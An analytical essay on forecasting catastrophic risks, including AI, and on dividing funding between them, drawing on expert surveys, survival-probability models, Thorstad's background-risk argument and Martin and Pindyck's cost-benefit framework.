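The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has more recent estimates, from a survey in May and June 2026. The survey used the tournament's definition of a catastrophe and asked about two scenarios. These were slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. With rapid progress, the median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%.

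For a single forecaster, the 5-point difference would be the chance of a catastrophe from some other cause and none from AI. It excludes futures with both, so the full chance of a catastrophe from another cause could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. If such catastrophes were independent of AI catastrophes, it would be about 5.6%.

We can use the survey to roughly estimate how AI progress changes the other risks. With slow progress, the median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI. If AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%, which leaves 4.7% for catastrophes from other causes alone. That is close to the 5% for rapid progress, so the experts may have expected AI's harmful and helpful effects on the other risks to roughly cancel out.

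This inference is fragile because it combines medians that may come from different people, and because it depends on how each person classified a pandemic that someone had caused with AI's help. Some forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they found it hard to imagine a catastrophe without AI, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. If most forecasters counted AI-assisted pandemics as AI catastrophes, biological risk could have risen sharply without changing the 5%.

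Different definitions of catastrophe also explain much of the apparent conflict between surveys. This panel's median expert gave only a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 even with rapid progress, whereas the Delphi experts gave at least 5% for each of 24 AI risks. But $100 billion in losses can count as catastrophic in the Delphi study, while the panel's definition requires more than 800 million deaths. A funder therefore can't compare the two surveys' figures directly.

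### How accurate have the forecasters been?

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on long-range forecasts is slow and good substitutes for the outcomes are hard to find. The best available evidence comes from shorter-range questions.

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. Both groups were too optimistic about climate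 technology.

Across all 38 questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals failed to beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Those rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

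Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk, so a funder can't use it to decide whose estimates to trust. The choice matters because the experts' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, nearly six times the superforecasters' 2.13%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of debate moved neither side much.

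Estimates of small probabilities can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a related survey of the public, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than in percentages. An employee of the institute thought that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Joint risks are smaller than the individual risks they combine, so estimates of them are likely to be especially sensitive to a question's wording.

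### Forecasts about AI and biology

The Active Site trial of beginners in a laboratory tested forecasters on a question closer to a funder's needs. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people what share of each group would complete the three core laboratory tasks:

| Median forecast | Internet only | AI and internet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
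| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no significant difference. The superforecasters' forecasts of the two completion rates were the most accurate, and the virologists' were the least. But the virologists were closer on the effect of AI, because they expected it to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double the rate. The groups were so small that either comparison could be partly luck.

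Forecasters made the opposite mistake about written tests, expecting AI to take longer to do well on them than it did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, AI had matched top virologists on a troubleshooting test, which most participants in the institute's 2025 survey expected only after 2030, and could probably also give strong answers to long questions about biological threats, another capability in the survey.

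Forecasters thus predicted that AI would pass the tests later than it did, but overestimated how much practical help it would provide once it was that capable. When someone multiplies the chance of a capability by its effect on risk, errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out. A funder deciding whether to pay for a safeguard now can't rely on that, because errors about timing and about the size of the effect require different changes to the plan.

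After seeing the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, so they could partly have been imitating each other.

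The forecasters imagined a future trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. They judged that this fivefold uplift would roughly double the outbreak risk, raising their median estimate from 0.3% to 0.7%. Those figures would fit if beginners accounted for 0.1 percentage points of the original risk, and laboratory accidents and skilled attackers for the other 0.2. Multiplying the beginners' part by five gives 0.5 points, and adding the rest gives 0.7%. The survey didn't ask for such a breakdown, but it would help show how much a safeguard could achieve. With the split above, a safeguard that stopped only beginners could remove at most 0.5 points.

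The forecasters considered such a result unlikely any time soon. They expected about 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in 2030. They had greatly underestimated AI on written tests, so a funder shouldn't treat those figures as upper limits.

### Should anyone use a single probability?

Some researchers think the problem starts with asking for a probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single number doesn't show whether a person means randomness or ignorance. Lohn's example is a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. You know that between one and four of the six sides have a star. From the sides you have seen, you might also estimate the probability of rolling a star at one in three.

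Lohn proposes dividing confidence into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance, which add up to 1. *Belief* is C, the strength of the evidence for the catastrophe. *Plausibility* is C plus ignorance, or everything the evidence doesn't rule out. The probability is C ÷ (C + N), which leaves ignorance out.

| | C | N | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
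| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The die | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| A well-understood catastrophe | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A poorly understood catastrophe | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

Two people who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% could therefore be in very different positions. The last row also shows how unstable a probability can be when there is little evidence. If new research raised C from 0.001 to 0.003, the probability would rise from 25% to 50%. Estimates of how one catastrophe would affect another are likely to be unstable for the same reason.

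A budget still implies a judgment about probability. Suppose a $1 billion project would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. Judged by expected losses, the project is worth funding only if that chance is above 0.2%, so a funder who accepts or rejects it is acting as if the chance is above or below that threshold. In the last row of the table, Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%. The threshold lies between them, so these two figures alone can't settle the decision. Similarly, a funder who leaves the link between two risks out of the calculation is in effect assuming that they are independent.

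Using Plausibility as the probability would be a poor solution, because it is high for any danger that people know little about. It would direct money towards the least-studied risks whether or not they were large. Combining experts' answers is also difficult. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 32% if the rest is ignorance, but 3% or 4.2%, depending on the method, if the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe. Lohn acknowledges this weakness and recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

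That seems right, because the extra answers help with a different decision. The two catastrophes in the table with a 25% probability might warrant the same spending on protection today, but research is much more valuable for the poorly understood one because it could change the estimate a lot. A funder might also avoid long commitments on that one.

Neither approach helps with disasters that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate their likelihood and cost. The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. The same method could cover compound risks, although underwriters would have even less experience to draw on.

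A funder may not need accurate probabilities if different models agree about which project is best. Jackson and colleagues regard such agreement as a good sign even when the models' estimates of total harm differ widely. But models that all assume independence could agree for that reason alone. In the Delphi example, they would all rank the capabilities project above the inequality project, which would be wrong if a common cause linked the two 12% risks. Agreement is much stronger evidence when the models make different assumptions about how the risks are linked.

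## What changes when survival means escaping every risk?

To get through the century safely, humanity has to escape every existential catastrophe, because any one of them would be enough to destroy its prospects. If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping them all is the product of the chances of escaping each:

survival = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Here s₁ is the chance of surviving the first risk, or 1 minus the probability of that catastrophe. A project that cuts the first risk by an amount d raises s₁ to s₁ + d, so the overall chance of survival rises by

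gain = d × s₂ × … × sₙ

In other words, the gain is d times the chance of surviving all the other risks.

On Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, the chance of surviving both is 0.90 × 0.97, or 87.3%. Removing one percentage point of AI risk raises that chance by 0.97 points, while removing one point of pandemic risk raises it by only 0.90. This is because preventing a pandemic catastrophe doesn't save humanity if an AI catastrophe happens anyway, which has a 10% chance. After an AI catastrophe is prevented, the chance that a pandemic causes one instead is only 3%.

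Equal cuts are therefore worth most against the largest risk, because a high AI risk lowers the value of cutting other risks. It doesn't change the value of a given cut in AI risk itself. If AI risk were 50%, removing one point of it would still add 0.97 points to the chance of survival, but removing one point of pandemic risk would add only 0.50. The philosopher Adam Elga notes that Ord covers this effect in Appendix D of *The Precipice*.

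The formula also makes projects against different risks complements. Eliminating the AI risk alone would add 9.7 percentage points to the chance of survival, and eliminating the pandemic risk alone would add 2.7. Eliminating both would add 12.7 points, which is 0.3 more than the sum. The effect is small here. Two projects that each halve the same risk are instead substitutes, because together they add less than the sum of their separate gains.

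All of this applies only to catastrophes that humanity can't recover from. Economic models in which society survives but is poorer treat background risk differently.

### Dividing a budget

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, work out the best way to divide a fixed budget between several independent risks. In their model, each dollar spent on a risk adds the same amount to the chance of surviving it:

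chance of surviving risk i = sᵢ + aᵢ × vᵢ

Here sᵢ is the chance of escaping risk i without any spending, vᵢ is the money spent on that risk, and aᵢ is its "addressability", or how much each dollar helps. The aim is to maximise the product of the chances of escaping each risk.

The best allocation depends on the ratio sᵢ ÷ aᵢ, which Elga and colleagues call complacency. The ratio reflects the cost of raising the chance of surviving a risk by a given proportion, such as 1% of its current level. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio. Spending raises the chance of surviving that risk, and therefore its ratio. Once the ratio reaches the next lowest, the two risks should share any further money equally, and so on until the budget runs out.

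Suppose a funder has $100 million and faces three risks, with invented numbers:

| Risk | Chance of surviving it now | Points added by the whole budget | Cost of a 1% proportional increase | Best allocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 50 | $0.8 million | $72.5 million |
| B | 50% | 40 | $1.25 million | $27.5 million |
| C | 90% | 5 | $18 million | $0 |

The first $45 million goes to A, which brings its ratio up to B's, and A and B then split the remaining $55 million. The chance of surviving all three risks rises from 18% to 41.9%. Giving everything to A would do almost as well, at 40.5%, but an even three-way split would reach only 32.9%, mainly because it wastes a third of the money on a risk that funding barely reduces.

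Money can do more good when spent on the catastrophe humanity is less likely to survive, even if it would raise the chance of surviving another catastrophe by many more percentage points. In one of Elga and colleagues' examples, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, so it has a 1.6% chance of surviving both. Raising the 4% to 9% brings the overall chance to 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% brings it to only 3.2%. The five-point increase helps more because it more than doubles the chance of surviving the first catastrophe, whereas the forty-point increase only doubles the chance of surviving the second.

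### How people divide the money

Elga and colleagues then ran two online experiments with 2,072 American participants to test whether people allocate money in this way. In the first, 783 people each played the director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk. They saw the probability of each of three independent disasters and how much spending would reduce it, then divided a hypothetical $100 million to minimise the chance that any of the disasters happened. Each person solved six of 120 such problems.

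The participants spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured this with entropy, which for three risks runs from 0, when one risk gets everything, to about 1.10, when all three get the same. The best allocations had a mean entropy of 0.83, and the participants' had a mean of 1.03. The comparison appears to use the average allocation for each problem, which may exaggerate the effect. If half of a group gave everything to one risk and half gave everything to another, the average would look balanced even though nobody had divided the money.

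People also gave too little weight to low chances of survival. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule that weighs the chance of survival and the effect of spending separately. The rule reproduces the best allocations with a weight of 3.63 on the chance of survival and 2.98 on the effect of spending. It reproduces the participants' choices with weights of 0.97 and 2.39. So participants gave the effect of spending about 80% of the weight they should have, but gave the chance of survival only about a quarter.

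The arithmetic might have been too hard, so the second experiment presented the same problems in easier forms. One group of 797 people saw the chances of avoiding each disaster instead of the chances of suffering it. Another 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance, which gave them the important ratio directly. Neither change improved the allocations. The multiplying factor may have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed a question that checked whether they were following the task, compared with about 34% of the others.

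Elga and colleagues therefore advise against asking decision-makers to compare projects one at a time. It may be better to show them several complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on the chance that any catastrophe happens. This is sensible because whoever prepares the labels does the multiplication for the decision-maker. But the experiments didn't test this format, and the participants were laypeople without a real budget. The model also assumes that the thousandth dollar helps as much as the first, which is rarely true. If returns diminish, the best allocation is more even than the model implies, so some of the participants' caution might work better in practice than in the experiments.

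### Does it matter when the risks are low?

The experiments used much higher risks than most estimates of the real ones. In the paper's illustrated example, the three disasters have probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, so the chance of escaping them all is less than 0.1%. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Elga's EA Forum post about the study, objected that multiplying the chances of survival makes little difference when every risk is below about 10%. Each chance is then close to 1, so multiplying by it changes almost nothing. A funder can add up the risk reductions and spend the money wherever a dollar removes the most percentage points.

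Elga replied that if, for example, the chance of surviving one risk is 90% and the chance of surviving another is 99%, a small improvement in the first adds 10% more to the overall chance of survival than an equal improvement in the second. If the first chance is 80%, it adds about 24% more. He agreed that the difference is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%.

Grilo's objection seems right for anyone who accepts figures like Ord's. A 10% advantage is far smaller than the gap between experts' and superforecasters' estimates of AI risk. A slightly more effective pandemic project would also outweigh it, by removing 1.1 points of risk with the resources needed to remove one point of AI risk.

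### If AI risk is very high

Some people put AI risk far above 10%, and for them the product matters much more. The table assumes a 3% risk from engineered pandemics:

| AI risk | Gain from removing 1 point of AI risk | Gain from removing 1 point of pandemic risk | AI gain ÷ pandemic gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| 25% | 0.97 | 0.75 | 1.29 |
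| 50% | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.94 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.10 | 9.70 |

The adjustment is noticeable at 25%, the middle of Cotra's range, but could easily be smaller than the difference in how neglected the two fields are. It dominates at 90%, the AI risk used in an example in the EA Forum post *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice*, alongside risks of 10% from biology and 1% from asteroids. By the post's rule, someone should choose a career in biology over AI only if they could remove at least nine times as many percentage points of risk there.

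Someone who thinks AI safety work is nearly hopeless could accept this calculation and still prefer to work on biological risk. The calculation compares equal cuts in each risk, but a person who puts AI risk at 90% probably also thinks the problem is very hard. If so, a dollar or a career might remove far fewer points of AI risk than an optimist would expect.

The discount also applies only to humanity's long-term survival. If an AI catastrophe comes in 2045, a programme that prevented a pandemic in 2035 will still have given many people ten more years of life. A funder who values those years should count them in full, however high the later risk is.

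### Risk in later centuries

The other risks can include ones from later centuries. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people overestimate the value of preventing extinction because they overlook later dangers. Humanity might escape an engineered pandemic now but die out from something else two centuries later.

A simple model, which *High risk, low reward*, a related paper by Thorstad, takes from Ord, shows how much this could matter. Suppose every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected number of centuries ahead is then (1 − r) ÷ r, which is four if the risk is 20% and 999 if it is 0.1%. A project that removes d from this century's risk adds, on average,

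d ÷ r centuries

Removing one percentage point from this century's risk adds about five years of human existence if the risk is 20% a century, and a hundred years if it is 1%. A proportional cut has the same value at any level of risk. Halving this century's risk adds 50 years, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and eliminating it adds only 100. Reducing the risk by a tenth in every century from now on, from 20% to 18%, would add only about 56 years.

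Thorstad applies the argument to a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whose more recent biodefence plan came up earlier. They imagined a $250 billion programme that reduced the risk of a biological extinction by 1% of its current level, in a world that could otherwise support 10 billion people for a million years. In one of their three versions, the biological risk is between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 7,000 per century:

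| Assumptions | Cost per year of life saved |
| --- | --- |
| Original estimate, with no background risk | $18 to $50 |
| Total risk of 1% a century, programme works in every century | $18 to $50 |
| Total risk of 20% a century, programme works in every century | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| Total risk of 1% a century, programme works only in this century | $1,800 to $5,000 |
| Total risk of 20% a century, programme works only in this century | $35,000 to $100,000 |

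For comparison, Thorstad estimates that the best global health programmes cost about $100 per year of life. The programme looks more cost-effective than these under the original estimate, but far less so under the estimate in the last row.

How much this counts against biosecurity depends on the other numbers. When the programme works only in this century, its cost-effectiveness depends on biology's share of the total risk, which this version assumes is tiny. Ord estimates the risk at about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 6 for all existential risks, which makes biology's share a fifth. With that share, the same formula gives $125 per year of life. The programme is also very expensive for what it achieves. If $1 billion could halve the biological risk, which is roughly what supporters of Snyder-Beattie's plan hope, the cost would be about one cent per year of life. The results depend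 heavily on background risk, but even more on assumptions about the programme.

Thorstad also points out a "dialectical flip". People who want more spending on existential risk often argue that the danger is very high. In this model, this claim supports their opponents' case, because a high risk that continues for centuries leaves less of a future to save.

Later risk lowers the value of surviving this century by the same proportion whichever catastrophe a project prevents. So it doesn't change how AI, pandemics and nuclear war rank for a funder choosing between them, unless some of the projects also affect later risks. It matters more to a funder who is comparing all three with global health or other work that helps people soon.

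### What if the danger passes?

The main reply to Thorstad is that risk may not stay high. *High risk, low reward* examines this possibility, known as the time of perils hypothesis. It supposes that risk is 20% a century for now and then falls permanently. The table gives the value, in centuries, of reducing this century's risk by a tenth:

| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Two dangerous centuries | Ten dangerous centuries | Fifty dangerous centuries |
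| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The project is enormously valuable if the danger is brief and the later risk is tiny, but otherwise worth little. The paper compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person should try hard to survive it. If it lasts a year, survival is so unlikely that it makes more sense to enjoy the time left.

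Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. People usually attribute today's high risk to new technology, and future technology will be more powerful. Hopes that humanity will become wiser lack detail, and the economic argument that richer societies will spend enough on safety assumes that governments act sensibly. But *High risk, low reward* sets aside the argument many of his opponents find most convincing, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period.

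The EA Forum post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* relies on that argument. It says a funder only has to believe that the danger might pass, not that it will. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever reduce extinction risk to almost nothing, and a 10% chance that it would survive long enough to do so. Together these make preventing extinction now a hundred times less valuable than if a safe future were guaranteed. But by some estimates, so many people could live in the future that a hundredth of them would still outweigh everyone alive today.

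Even a small chance that later risk is very low can greatly increase the expected length of the future. Suppose there is a 99% chance that later risk is 20% a century and a 1% chance that it is 0.01%. Surviving this century then adds an average of five centuries in the dangerous case and 10,000 in the safe one, or about 105 overall. Averaging the two risks first gives 19.8% a century and a future of only about five centuries, which is too short by a factor of about 20.

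*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply, argues that the background risk of extinction may be much lower than 0.1% a year, and that only extinction itself should count. A nuclear war that destroyed civilisation would probably leave survivors, whose descendants could live for a very long time. This is a fair point against using high estimates of existential risk in a model of extinction. But if civilisation never recovered, that long future might contain much less of value.

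The reply succeeds against the claim that high risk today makes prevention pointless. But as a commenter on *Contra Thorstad* points out, the case for reducing existential risk then needs the extra premise that some technology could remove nearly all later danger. People who don't believe in superintelligence have little reason to accept that premise. The case also depends on small chances of enormous futures, and some people are unwilling to base a budget on those.

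If AI ends the danger, other safety work may also be useful only for a short time. A commenter in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025) makes this point about asteroid monitoring. Monitoring might run for three decades before AI became so powerful that people no longer needed to spot asteroids. Asteroid strikes are so rare that three decades of monitoring would probably prevent none. This reasoning weakens the case for pandemic and nuclear work much less, because those dangers may be greatest before AI becomes that powerful.

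### When the risks aren't independent

The product of separate chances is correct only if the risks are independent. The more general rule is

gain = d × (1 − q)

where q is the chance that another existential catastrophe happens anyway in the futures where the project prevents one. With independent risks, q is just the total risk from everything else. If catastrophes tend to occur in the same futures, q is higher.

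According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes, Ord expects most pairs of risks to be positively correlated. The notes also suggest checking any ranking by assuming first that the risks are independent, then that they coincide as often as possible, and then that they never coincide. The table applies this check to a 10% risk from AI and a 3% risk from pandemics, and adds an intermediate case. The table assumes that any clustering comes from a common cause that neither project addresses, and that each project prevents a typical sample of the catastrophes it targets.

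| How the risks are related | Gain from removing 1 point of pandemic risk | Gain from removing 1 point of AI risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They never happen in the same future | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| They are independent | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Half of pandemic catastrophes happen in futures with an AI catastrophe | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| All of them do | 0 | 0.70 |

The AI project's advantage grows from 8% with independent risks to 70% in the intermediate case. So even at levels of risk where Grilo is right that the product hardly matters, dependence between the risks could matter a lot. Dependence favours work on the larger risk, because an AI catastrophe would make most pandemic prevention futile before a pandemic would make most AI safety work futile.

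Why the catastrophes cluster matters just as much. The pandemic project keeps most of its value if pandemics trigger the AI catastrophes. A project that removes a common cause can save futures that neither separate project could. In a future where both catastrophes would have happened, preventing only one achieves nothing, so someone who evaluated the project against each risk separately would give it no credit for preventing both.

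Thorstad's calculation for biosecurity uses the first row, since it assumes that biological and other catastrophes never fall in the same century. This assumption favours biosecurity most, so correcting it would slightly strengthen his conclusion. The career model instead assumes independence. When a commenter questioned this, the model's author replied that uncertainty about AI is probably unrelated to uncertainty about pandemics. That is doubtful, because AI may make pandemics more likely, and both risks depend on how well governments handle dangerous technology.

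Dependence between centuries, by contrast, raises the value of prevention. Thorstad's simple model applies the same known chance of survival to every century, but nobody knows what that chance is. In the example with a 99% chance of high later risk and a 1% chance of very low risk, surviving ten more centuries would raise the probability of the low-risk case from 1% to about 9%, and surviving thirty would raise it to about 89%. Each century that humanity survives makes the next one look safer, so the expected future is longer than it would be under a single fixed risk, and surviving this century is worth more.

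## When should a worthwhile project against catastrophe be left undone?

Unlike a funder with a fixed budget, a government has to decide how much to spend in total as well as how to divide it. The usual test is to fund every project whose benefit exceeds its cost. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this test can fail when projects are large compared with the economy. Each of several catastrophes may be worth averting when judged alone, yet averting all of them may be a mistake.

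They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by willingness to pay, which is the largest share of its consumption that society would give up, now and forever, to remove the danger. They measure the cost as the share society would actually have to give up through a permanent tax on consumption.

The results depend on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If risk aversion is 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone who has half as much to spend. At 2 it is worth four times as much, and at 4, sixteen times. Economists who study finance and growth typically use values between 2 and 5.

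### Two catastrophes that each halve consumption

Suppose that people consume 1 unit today and would consume 1 unit at some later date, but two catastrophes are certain to happen in between unless society averts them. Each would halve consumption, so the two together would cut it to a quarter. With risk aversion of 2 and no discounting of the future,

welfare = −(1 ÷ consumption today + 1 ÷ consumption later)

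Welfare is negative on this scale, and closer to zero is better. If society averts neither catastrophe, welfare is −(1 + 4), or −5. People would give up at most 40% of their consumption in both periods to avert one catastrophe, because that sacrifice would bring welfare back to −5. They would give up at most 60% to avert both.

Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Either project passes the usual test, since 40% is more than 35%.

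| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Averting exactly one of the two catastrophes is best, though averting both is better than averting neither. The catastrophes are identical, so it doesn't matter which one society averts.

Each catastrophe does more harm when the other also happens. Before any taxes, halving consumption from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers welfare by 2, while halving it from 1 to 0.5 lowers welfare by only 1. Once society has averted one catastrophe, it would give up at most a third of its remaining consumption to avert the other, which is less than the 35% cost. The projects are therefore substitutes, even though neither catastrophe makes the other more likely.

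### How one project raises the hurdle for the next

In the full model, catastrophes of several kinds arrive at random and can recur. Each one permanently reduces consumption by a random share. To compare projects, Martin and Pindyck convert willingness to pay (w) and cost (τ) into measures of welfare, where η is risk aversion and is greater than 1:

B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1

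The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of all the (1 + K)s)

In their words, "benefits add, costs multiply". If society is already going to avert catastrophe 1, it should avert catastrophe 2 as well only if

B₂ ÷ K₂ > 1 + B₁

The usual test only requires this ratio to exceed 1. The minimum ratio for the next project rises with the value of the project that society has already chosen.

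For example, suppose that risk aversion is 3, that averting one catastrophe is worth 60% of consumption, and that averting another is worth 20% and costs 10%. The smaller project's ratio is about 2.4, which would justify it on its own, but the larger project raises the hurdle to 6.25. Averting both catastrophes is worth 61.7% of consumption, only 1.7 percentage points more than averting the larger one alone.

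It might seem sensible to start with the best project and keep adding the next best until the hurdle becomes too high. That can also go wrong. In another of their examples, with risk aversion of 2, averting catastrophe A costs a third of consumption and is worth half. Averting B or C costs 20% each and is worth 37.5% each. The table expresses the result of each choice as the permanent rise in consumption that would be equally good:

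| Catastrophes averted | Equivalent rise in consumption |
| --- | --- |
| A | 33% |
| B or C | 28% |
| A and either B or C | 39% |
| All three | 37% |
| B and C | 41% |

A is the best single choice. Someone who began with A would then add B, find that adding C made things worse, and stop at 39%. The best combination is B and C without A, because together they provide more protection for only slightly more money.

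No simple ranking is reliable, so a planner has to compare every combination of projects to find the best one. A computer can do this easily when there are few projects, since seven projects allow only 128 combinations. The planner can shorten the search by safely excluding any project that costs more than it is worth on its own, and including any project that passes the usual cost-benefit test and has both the highest benefit and the lowest cost of all.

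The problem can arise even when each project is small. Suppose there are many independent catastrophes, and averting each would cost 1.5% of consumption and be worth 2%. The usual test supports averting them all, however many there are. But with risk aversion of 2, society should avert only 17, which would take about 23% of its consumption. With risk aversion of 4, it should avert only six.

If risk aversion is exactly 1, the usual test works. Halving consumption is then equally bad whether people are rich or poor, so averting one catastrophe doesn't change the value of averting another. If risk aversion is high enough, however, society should avert only one catastrophe.

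Most real projects would reduce a danger without eliminating it. The model also covers such projects, and implies that the first part of a reduction is worth the most. With risk aversion of 2, people who would give up 40% of consumption to eliminate a danger would give up 25% to halve it.

### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck illustrate the method with rough figures for seven dangers. Willingness to pay for each takes the other six into account.

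| Catastrophe | Average time between events | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting | Willingness to pay, risk aversion 2 | Willingness to pay, risk aversion 4 | In the best set? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe pandemic | 50 years | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 250 years | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% | Only at 4 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 25 years | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% | Yes |
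| Bioterrorism | 25 years | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% | Only at 2 |
| Floods | 6 years | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 7 years | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% | Only at 2 |
| Earthquakes | 33 years | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | No |

Every project is worth more than it costs, but the best set contains only five of them at risk aversion 2 and four at risk aversion 4. Higher risk aversion gives more weight to the worst outcomes, so the project to avert the rare but severe climate catastrophe enters the set. The projects to avert bioterrorism and storms drop out, although each is worth more on its own than at risk aversion 2.

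On these figures, using the wrong test does little harm. At risk aversion 2, averting all seven catastrophes is as good as a permanent 27% rise in consumption, compared with 28.5% for averting the best five. At risk aversion 4, the figures are 48% and 51%. A government that ignored the interaction would therefore lose the equivalent of one or two percent of consumption.

Errors in the inputs could matter more. For nuclear terrorism, Martin and Pindyck take roughly the average of two estimates, about 7% and 0.5% a year. With the lower estimate and risk aversion of 2, averting nuclear terrorism would be worth only about 1% of consumption, so the project would fail even the usual test. Their 2% cost of averting pandemics is a guess, since they knew of no published estimate. They also assume that bioterrorism would be unlikely to kill many people, whereas Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million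 deaths for each epidemic that an attacker starts.

The table leaves out AI and nuclear war, the second of which they call much less likely. They describe the numbers as speculative and largely illustrative, so the table demonstrates the method but is a poor guide to what governments should fund.

### One policy against two kinds of terrorism

The table also assumes that each project affects only one danger. But a government that improved its intelligence services to stop nuclear terrorism might stop bioterrorism too. Martin and Pindyck treat the two as a single catastrophe whose frequency is the sum of the two frequencies, with nuclear and biological attacks occurring in proportion to their separate frequencies. The benefits still add up, but society pays for the project only once.

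Combining programmes can change which dangers are worth addressing. At risk aversion 4, the best set of projects includes one against nuclear terrorism but not one against bioterrorism, because a separate bioterrorism programme would cost 3% of consumption. On the same figures, a joint programme against both would be better than one against nuclear terrorism alone if it cost less than about 4.8% of consumption. The two separate programmes would cost about 6% in total, but that sum probably counts some spending twice, because both include better surveillance and intelligence.

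A policy can also reduce two dangers by different amounts. If it removes a share p₁ of one and p₂ of the other, its benefit is

p₁ × B₁ + p₂ × B₂

The same formula could apply to a safeguard on AI models that made both biological attacks and cyberattacks rarer. But the formula covers only a policy that acts on two dangers directly. Catastrophes occur independently in the model, so it can't represent a war that makes a pandemic more likely, or AI progress that raises several risks at once.

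### Two opposite effects of background risk

In this model, background risk makes averting a catastrophe more valuable, but a background risk of extinction makes it less valuable. Both results are correct because they concern different kinds of danger.

The two-period example can show both. If a single halving of consumption were the only danger, people would give up 33% of their consumption to avert it. Adding another danger changes that figure:

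| Other danger | Willingness to pay to avert the halving |
| --- | --- |
| None | 33% |
| Another halving of consumption | 40% |
| A 10% chance of extinction before the later date | 32% |
| A 50% chance of extinction before the later date | 25% |

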